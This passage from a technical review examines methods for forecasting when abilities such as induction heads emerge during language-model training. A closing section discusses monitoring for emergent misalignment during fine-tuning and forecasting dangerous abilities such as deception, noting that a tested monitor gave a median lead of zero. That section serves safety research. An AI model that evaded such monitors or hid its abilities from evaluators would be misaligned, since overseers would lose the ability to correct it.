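All the GPT-2 models had the same peak learning rate, 0.0005, and the same cosine decay. The learning rate first rose to that peak during a warm-up lasting 1% of the run, or 10 million tokens. The warm-up took 9,766 updates with batches of 16 sequences of 64 tokens, but only 19 with batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

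The runs with the smallest updates therefore spent much of the time before emergence at a low learning rate. At the other extreme, the learning rate had fallen to about 60% of its peak by the time the run with a batch size of 512 reached its transition.

As a rough correction, we can weight each update by its learning rate, so an update at half the peak rate counts as half an update. The last column assumes the cosine curve ends at zero.

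| (B, C) | Warm-up, in updates | Emergence, in updates | Equivalent updates at the peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 64) | 9,766 | 20,300 | 15,400 |
| (16, 256) | 2,441 | 6,700 | 5,500 |
| (16, 1,024) | 610 | 3,200 | 2,900 |
| (16, 2,048) | 305 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| (128, 1,024) | 76 | 970 | 920 |
| (512, 1,024) | 19 | 810 | 700 |

This correction changes the average slope for context length from −0.56 to −0.50, and the slope for batch size from −0.40 to −0.41. The schedule probably explains only a small part of either effect.

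The peak learning rate may matter more. Howe trained small transformers on an artificial language and measured the delay between the formation of a previous-token head and the start of copying. This delay became 2.27 times as long when the learning rate was halved and 2.35 times as long when the batch size was halved. The learning rate therefore mattered about as much as the batch size in that experiment, but the equation has no term for learning rate. Engineers usually raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch, so a forecast that accounts for batch size but not learning rate could be wrong in either direction, depending on the training recipe.

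### The same settings can give different results

The equation also has no term for the training text, the tokeniser or the optimiser. Two experiments with Pythia's settings show how much difference the training signal alone can make.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. For one model, they excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. That model never went through the usual sudden transition. At update 5,000, it completed repeated random strings correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5%. Batch size and context length were identical in all three runs, so the equation predicts a transition at the same point in training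 for each.

This is an extreme change to training, but smaller ones also have an effect. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sequence contributed to one induction head, then removed or duplicated the most influential sequences, which made up at most about 10% of the data in that stretch of training. Removing them delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or adding other sequences at random had almost no effect. The most influential sequences were highly repetitive and often contained LaTeX or XML markup.

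The GPT-2 models in the fit were trained on web text from CC100, while the Pythia models were trained on The Pile, which contains far more repetition. Pythia's transition comes later than the equation predicts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if repetition made the transition happen earlier.

### Pythia is later than predicted

For Pythia's settings, the equation predicts that induction emerges after about 410 updates. But in the five Pythia runs that Howe measured, induction was still almost absent at update 512 and had appeared by update 1,000. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) also places the emergence of induction heads at around update 1,000, based on eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models.

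Using a different measure doesn't close the gap, since the other three equations give between 320 and 450 updates. Unfamiliar models can't explain the gap either, because the fit included six Pythia models. The coefficients from the six repeated settings, which don't include Pythia, do worse and give about 330 updates.

Chen, Luo and Pan kept the official settings, data order and seeds but saved many more checkpoints than the public runs did, which helps narrow down when the rise began. In the 160-million-parameter model, their chosen induction head had reached a score of about 0.5 by update 800. Together with Howe's result for the public version of the same model, this means the rise probably began between updates 512 and 800, which is 1.25 to 2 times the predicted number.

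Induction heads took longer to form in the other three models, finishing at about update 1,000 with 70 million parameters, 1,200 with 31 million and 2,000 with 14 million. The two smallest models are outside the range of sizes in the fit, but the pattern suggests that model size may sometimes affect when induction heads form.

The levelling off at large batches and long contexts could explain why induction heads emerge late in Pythia. They emerged after about 810 updates with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Pythia uses twice that batch size and context length. Applying the shallow slopes observed at the upper end of each series, −0.13 for batch size and −0.16 for context length, gives an estimate of about 660 updates for Pythia. This is within the observed range, but it assumes that the two effects multiply.

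### Forecasts for larger open models

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models. The 7-billion-parameter version used batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. The equation gives about 270 updates for these settings, or 1.1 billion tokens.

But the warm-up lasted 2,000 updates. At update 270, the learning rate would have been 13% of its peak of 0.0003, or about 0.00004. That is less than a tenth of the rate at which most of the small GPT-2 models formed their induction heads. If progress depends on the accumulated learning rate, the model would need about 1,030 updates of this warm-up to match 270 updates at the peak rate. This rough estimate suggests that the warm-up alone could make the forecast wrong by a factor of nearly four. *Olmo 3* also lists a warm-up of 2,000 updates, and the equation gives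 about 225 updates for its 7-billion-parameter model and 175 for its 32-billion-parameter model.

Few large models have been measured early in training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, starting at update 10,000. Both models could already copy a repeated label by then, so these checkpoints can't show when the transition happened.

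Howe went back further, to an OLMo 2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens. It appears to come from the 1-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 21 billion tokens by update 10,000. That is 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens per update, for which the equation gives about 340 updates. The checkpoint is from roughly update 480. A previous-token head had begun to form by then, but the model could not yet copy.

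The equation fits the first generation of OLMo less well. Its developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, or about 4 billion tokens, which implies about 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. The equation gives about 320 updates, but the model passed Howe's threshold for copying roughly between updates 2,000 and 3,000, or between 8 and 12 billion tokens.

| Model | Sequences × tokens | Equation | Measurements |
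|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 to 410 million parameters | 1,024 × 2,048 | 410 | Absent at update 512, present at 1,000 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 512 × 4,096 | 340 | Absent near 480, present by 10,000 |
| OLMo, first generation | 2,048 × 2,048 | 320 | Weak near 2,000, clear near 3,000 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 1,024 × 4,096 | 270 | Present by 10,000 |

The comparison is not exact for the OLMo models, because the equation predicts when a head's score starts to rise, while Howe's threshold applies to the model's copying ability. In the first-generation model, the rise may have begun well before update 2,000. But Pythia went from almost no copying to an advantage of 9.7 nats in fewer than 500 updates, so a delay of more than 1,500 updates from the start of the rise to clear copying would be surprising. Levelling off is not enough to explain the result either, because the shallow slopes that work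 for Pythia predict only about 610 updates for this model. A slow warm-up or some other difference in the training recipe may be responsible.

Batch size can change during a large run. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run whose batch size grew 24-fold from about 1 million tokens, with the learning rate rising by the square root of each increase. Using the final batch size in the equation instead of the initial one would cut the forecast by more than two thirds.

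Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they suggest that the equation may apply mainly before the benefits of larger updates level off. That restriction is reasonable, but it excludes most current large models. The OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models, for example, exceed both the batch size and the context length at which the small runs show signs of levelling off. Aoyama and colleagues also expect the trend to hold in models larger than 7 billion parameters, because it was consistent across the sizes they studied. But all their models above 350 million parameters had the same batch size and context length, so the consistency is little evidence of how these settings affect large models.

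### What the equation is good for

The equation is most useful for planning small experiments with a similar recipe. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for example, it gives 2,900 updates. Saving checkpoints frequently between about half and twice that number would very probably capture the start of the transition. Within the tested range, the equation also reliably shows that larger batches and longer contexts mean fewer updates but more tokens before the transition.

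For a large run, it is safer to treat the equation's prediction as a lower bound on when induction heads will form. If none have formed by then, that alone doesn't suggest that training has gone wrong. To date the transition in a model like the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, developers could save a checkpoint every 50 updates from update 250 to update 3,000, for a total of 56 checkpoints in a run of more than 900,000 updates.

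## What else can predict an emergence point?

The fitted equation uses only batch size and context length, which engineers know before training starts, so it predicts the same emergence point for every run that shares those two values. A measurement made during the run can also reflect the learning rate, the training text and the seed, but it gives less warning. For abilities other than copying, researchers have tried to predict emergence by testing weaker models and analysing the structure of the task.

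### The previous-token head as an early signal

An induction head needs a previous-token head, so once the latter forms, an induction head may soon follow. Howe tested a forecast based on this idea on 45 small transformers. The models trained on an artificial language in which each token influences the next and passages recur within a sequence at varying distances. Thirty of the models had two layers and differed only in their seeds. The other 15 could not learn to copy, because ten trained on text without repetition and five had only one layer, so any forecast of an induction head in those runs would be a false alarm.

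Howe counted copying as learned when a model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats at two measurements in a row. The 30 normal models reached that point between updates 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest took about 1.3 times as many updates as the fastest. As an early warning, Howe used the point when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The models reached this score in almost the same order as they learned copying (ρ = 0.977), a median of 975 updates earlier.

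The training loss ranked the runs equally well when Howe chose the best threshold for it in hindsight. But the loss crossed that threshold a median of only 50 updates before emergence, and in at least one run it crossed afterwards. A rule that detects a change while it is happening can rank runs perfectly without forecasting anything, so Howe argues that studies should always report the lead time along with the correlation. The timing of small early improvements in copying was unrelated to when the full change occurred (ρ = −0.03).

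Howe used 15 of the 30 models to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 updates after the alarm. The emergence points of the other 15 models all fell within it. Without the alarm, an interval would have to be 1,750 updates wide, rather than 300, to cover all 30 models, so the alarm removed most of the uncertainty between seeds.

Howe then ran two blind tests, fixing the rule before training the new models. In the first, the network was wider and the text less repetitive, and the interval was right for all 10 models. In the second, Howe replaced the statistics of the language, and the interval was right for 9 of 10 models, which matches its 90% target. Neither test produced a false alarm. Howe logged each rule in a public code repository beforehand, although no outside body supervised this.

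### A language built to cause false alarms

This was an easy test of the rule in one respect, because attending to the previous token in Howe's first language was useful only where text repeated. Models trained on text without repetition therefore never formed a previous-token head, and the alarm never went off.

Howe then built a language in which the previous token also directly helps to predict the next one. Ten models trained on a version with no opportunity to learn copying all formed a previous-token head anyway, and the rule gave a false alarm for each of them.

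Ordinary text resembles this second language because previous-token heads are useful for predicting it even without copying. A developer who monitored only the previous-token head of a real language model should therefore expect false alarms.

Requiring two signs at once solved the problem in the artificial language. The alarm went off only if the model had a previous-token head and had also begun to copy slightly better at the same measurement. It gave no false alarms on the ten models that were blocked from learning to copy. In ten models that could learn to copy, the alarms came in exactly the same order as the emergence points, with a median lead of 1,900 updates. Partial copying didn't help predict timing by itself, but it was a useful check on the previous-token head.

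### From a fixed gap to a fixed fraction

The gap of about 975 updates held in both blind tests, but it more than doubled when Howe halved either the learning rate or the batch size. Both changes slow the whole process, so the two events happen later and further apart. With the learning rate halved, the gap would be about 2,200 updates, and a forecast that put the second event 825 to 1,125 updates after the first would be far too early.

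Howe found a more stable relation by dividing the date of the alarm by the date of emergence. Across 80 runs with different settings and both kinds of language, the median ratio was 0.843, and half of the runs fell between 0.825 and 0.865. This gives

emergence date ≈ 1.19 × alarm date.

Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the 80 runs, so it needed a separate test. For the third blind test, Howe predicted that the emergence point would fall between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm date, and trained five models at a new learning rate. All five emergence points fell within that range.

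The ratio gives a much less precise forecast than the fixed gap. For an alarm at update 5,500, the fixed gap gives a range of 6,325 to 6,625 updates, while the ratio gives 6,105 to 7,480. The ratio's range is 1,375 updates wide, not much narrower than the spread between Howe's 30 seeds. The five new models had ratios between 1.16 and 1.23, so a tighter interval might have worked, but five runs at one new setting can't establish that.

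If the ratio stayed about the same when Howe halved the batch size, the emergence point must have roughly doubled, whereas Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts a delay of only 29%. The two results are compatible if Howe's batches were far below the critical batch size, where halving the batch should nearly double the number of updates.

Nobody knows why the ratio is about 0.84. Howe suggests that copying must compete with other patterns in the data for influence on the weights, but has not tested this. The forecasts also cover only one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, and researchers can make them only if they already know which mechanism comes first.

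A fixed ratio would also give little warning of early changes. Pythia's induction heads form by about update 1,000, so the alarm would come at most 160 updates before that. For an ability that appeared at update 50,000, the same ratio would give nearly 8,000 updates of warning, but no one has checked whether the ratio holds for late abilities.

### The same signal in public models

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, applied a similar rule to public models. Dong dated each head to the point where its attention score first passed 0.5, interpolating between checkpoints. In five Pythia models, the date for induction heads was 1.241 times the date for the previous-token head. Dong then used this fixed ratio to predict when induction heads would emerge in six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25%, with a median error of 5%. A model from the first OLMo generation had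 a ratio of 1.244.

The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints makes this apparently strong support for Howe's rule hard to interpret. In Howe's measurements, the previous-token score was 0.37 at update 512, and the induction score rose from 0.02 at that update to 0.93 at update 1,000, the next public checkpoint. If Dong's measurements were similar, both scores passed 0.5 between these two checkpoints, and both dates come from interpolation.

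Suppose the previous-token score had risen to 0.9 by update 1,000 (an invented figure). Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, as Dong did, gives update 603 for the previous-token head and 729 for the induction head. Their ratio is 1.21, close to Dong's 1.241. This ratio would be the same whatever the heads did between the two checkpoints. Chen, Luo and Pan's denser checkpoints would allow a fairer test.

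One of Dong's variants avoids part of this problem. It used a single previous-token score from update 512, when copying was still absent, and predicted the six dates with a median error of 12.8%. However, the true dates were still interpolated. All Pythia models also make the transition at about the same time, so predicting the usual date for every model might do nearly as well.

In Dong's experiments, the training text also determined whether induction heads formed at all. Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on plain text mixed with repeated passages. In 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% of the mixture or less, no induction heads formed within the training budget. At 28%, they formed in four runs out of five. Larger batches did not make induction heads form when the share was too low, but they shortened the wait when it was high enough. The waiting time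 was then proportional to batch size raised to the power −0.33, close to the −0.37 in Aoyama and colleagues' equation.

The 26% figure is specific to this set-up, since Pythia's original training produced induction heads without any added repetition. But as in Şahin and colleagues' experiment, a forecast based only on batch size and context length would predict an emergence point even for the runs that never made the transition.

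### Signals that need no known mechanism

For most abilities, nobody knows which internal part forms first. A more general signal would have to reveal a change without requiring researchers to know which part to watch. The best-studied candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways a model's weights can change slightly without raising the loss.

The definition starts with the volume V of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

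V ∝ ε^λ,

leaving out a logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. Take a model with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, the settings form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights make no difference, and researchers also read it as a sign of a simpler model.

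Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout training for a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which divided training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

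| Updates | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common longer phrases and begins to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The coefficient gave these boundaries without using any information about induction heads, so the match is good evidence that it picks up real changes. But it identifies stages and does not forecast them. Someone watching the curve during training might see it level off without knowing which ability would come next, or when. Barez and colleagues note that no one has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

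One possible early sign appeared between updates 900 and 6,500, when the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the model's vectors. Hoogland and colleagues could identify those heads because they knew which ones had formed the circuit by the end of training.

Other general signals have had less testing. In 2026, Hennick and Corlouer proposed spectral signals, based on the eigenvalues of a matrix, and applied them to four kinds of transition. According to Howe, they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes another internal signal, in an image model, that diverged from its normal course about eight epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy did. That result comes from one seed per condition and depends on thresholds chosen afterwards. The early divergence also did not show whether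 accuracy would get better or worse.

Howe's results with a spectral signal are a reason for caution. In a collection of 466 grokking runs, the signal seemed to give 34,200 updates of warning. In a new test with rules set beforehand, it gave false alarms on runs that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training set-up rather than the approach of the new ability.

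### Fine-tuning weaker models

Another approach is to find how capable a model must be before an ability appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which small models do no better than guessing when given only a few examples in the prompt. Training the models briefly on the task itself (fine-tuning) lowered the capability they needed to succeed, and more fine-tuning data lowered it further.

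Snell and colleagues measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss, L, because models of different sizes with equal loss perform alike. They describe accuracy by a line that is flat at first and then rises:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the accuracy from guessing, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then assume that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

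E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

Fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data gives estimates of k, α and C. Setting D to the handful of examples in the prompt then gives a prediction of when models will succeed without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on the OpenLLaMA models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They fitted the equation to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which still scored at chance, and checked the prediction against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They measured how far ahead the method works by leaving out the strongest checkpoints. The last column compares the compute used for the first model that succeeded with that used for the strongest model in the fit.

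| Benchmark | Task | Compute ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

The 0.1-nat margin is wide in terms of model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model almost always failed. They predicted that success would begin about 0.15 nats beyond that model, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Since 0.15 nats on that curve corresponds to a model more than four times as large, an error of 0.1 nats would mean a factor of two to three in size, although most of the errors on the four benchmarks were much smaller. Checking the APPS prediction would require training a larger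 model on LLaMA 2's data.

The method's main advantage over Howe's is that it needs no knowledge of the mechanism. It does need a task with training examples, and it predicts a loss rather than a date, so engineers must combine it with a forecast of the loss to get a date. Snell and colleagues expect it to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents. They also point out that developers have forecast scores across a thousandfold increase in compute for abilities that had already begun to improve, but predicting when improvement will start is much harder.

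### Using expert solutions

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) predict further ahead without fine-tuning. They give the model an expert-written solution and record how well the model predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial steps when given the steps before them.

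Patel and colleagues calculate 80 measures of this kind, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions, with extra weight on rare tokens or on points where the model is uncertain. These measures follow smooth power laws during training, so early checkpoints can predict later values. They then predict accuracy from the measures. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, this method had roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

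Patel and colleagues predict how accurate a model will be, while Snell and colleagues predict where accuracy first rises above chance, so Patel's results can't be compared directly with Snell's fourfold lead. A forecast can have a small average error and still put a sudden rise in the wrong place.

### Deriving the date from the task

If researchers know exactly what a model has to learn, they may be able to work out how the emergence point depends on the data. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues did this in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2025) for an artificial language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties. Entities and properties belonged to ten classes, and an entity could only have properties from its own class, so a telephone could ring but not walk.

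The training text contained only some of the valid pairs, so the model had to infer the classes to judge the rest. If a man and a lawyer share several properties, they probably belong to the same class, so a property seen with one is likely to be valid for the other.

Lubana and colleagues compare this to percolation, the study of when scattered links join up into one large network. Here, a link connects an entity and a property whenever the model has learned that they go together. With few links, the entities and properties form many small, separate groups. Beyond a critical number of links, one group suddenly connects much of the class.

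A short calculation gives the critical number. Suppose a class has E entities, K properties and m links placed at random. Each entity then has m/E links on average, and each property has m/K. Going from an entity to its properties and on to their other entities leads to about (m/E) × (m/K) new entities. The group keeps growing if this number is greater than one, so the critical number of links is

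m = √(E × K).

For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs.

If links accumulate steadily during training, the emergence point should be proportional to √(E × K). With the number of entities (E) fixed, quadrupling the number of properties (K) should double the number of updates needed. Lubana and colleagues tested this by training models on languages with different numbers of properties and dividing the update count by the square root of that number. The performance curves for judging which properties fit which entities then began to rise at the same point, as predicted. The models learned grammar at the same time regardless of the number of properties, as expected, because the grammar does not depend on them.

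The theory did not fit another task, in which the models had to put scrambled sentences back in order. For sentences that describe an entity's properties, the emergence point grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties would take eight times as many updates instead of twice as many. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this exponent. The theory also predicts only how the emergence point scales, so finding the point itself requires at least one training run.

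No one has yet extended such a derivation to ordinary text, where researchers can't list the entities, properties and classes. Zhao still considers it an open problem whether small runs and internal measurements can predict an emergence threshold.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | How far ahead | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings equation (Aoyama and colleagues) | Batch size and context length | When induction heads begin to form | Before training | Runs left out of the fit |
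| Previous-token signal (Howe) | A known mechanism, frequent measurements and calibration runs | When one run learns to copy | About 16% of the time to emergence | Three blind tests on small models |
| Local learning coefficient (Hoogland and colleagues) | Saved checkpoints | Nothing yet, but it separates stages | No lead | Comparison with changes found afterwards |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Weaker models and training examples for the task | The loss at which an ability appears | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Four benchmarks with known outcomes |
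| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Written solutions and early checkpoints | Later accuracy | 18 times the compute | Comparison with forecasts from loss and compute |
| Percolation (Lubana and colleagues) | The full structure of the data | How the date scales with the number of properties | Before training, given one earlier run | One artificial language |

For induction heads, engineers can use the equation to estimate when to start measuring, then use the previous-token signal to narrow down when the heads will emerge in their particular run. For an ability whose mechanism is unknown, fine-tuning is the best-supported method.

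### Judging a half-trained model

Lubana and colleagues point out that proposed rules for managing AI risk assume developers can anticipate what a system will be able to do. Snell and colleagues write that policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous abilities, such as deception or help with biological weapons. Lavie and colleagues warn that if such an ability appears without any earlier sign, a model could move into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared for it.

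Developers mostly rely on repeated tests of behaviour during training, but a failed test is weak evidence that the next checkpoint will fail too. In the Pythia models that Dong examined, the induction score was almost perfectly flat before it rose, so even repeated measurements would not have shown that a rise was coming.

Fine-tuning a checkpoint before testing it gives a more cautious estimate. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, models that could only guess when prompted did clearly better after fine-tuning, sometimes on just a few hundred examples. The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the change or brings out an ability already there. Either way, evaluators who only prompt the model would underestimate what someone with access to the weights could achieve.

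Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, hopes that developers will be able to watch for precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene during training. Barez and colleagues are more cautious because, in nearly all the studies they reviewed, researchers analysed the finished mechanism before searching earlier checkpoints for signs of it. Howe's blind tests avoid this weakness, but they cover only copying, which is harmless and unusually well understood.

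A monitor can also be accurate but too late to give advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a method for detecting when fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general. Of 24 alarms, 4 came before the model crossed the danger threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 afterwards, for a median lead of zero. Developers could use such a monitor to decide when to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint, but not to predict how the model will change with further training.

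A miss can also do more harm than a false alarm. Barez and colleagues discuss using smaller models or partly trained checkpoints to forecast whether a model will memorise a particular text. A false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the text. For the same reason, sensitive alarms are better for dangerous abilities, as long as they don't go off so often that developers start to ignore them.

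Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the ability can't develop, but developers of the largest models usually have only a single run. Howe therefore recommends building a library of blocked runs, for example by removing the data that an ability depends on. In some of them, training should still favor the precursor, because the simple alarm failed in every run of that kind.
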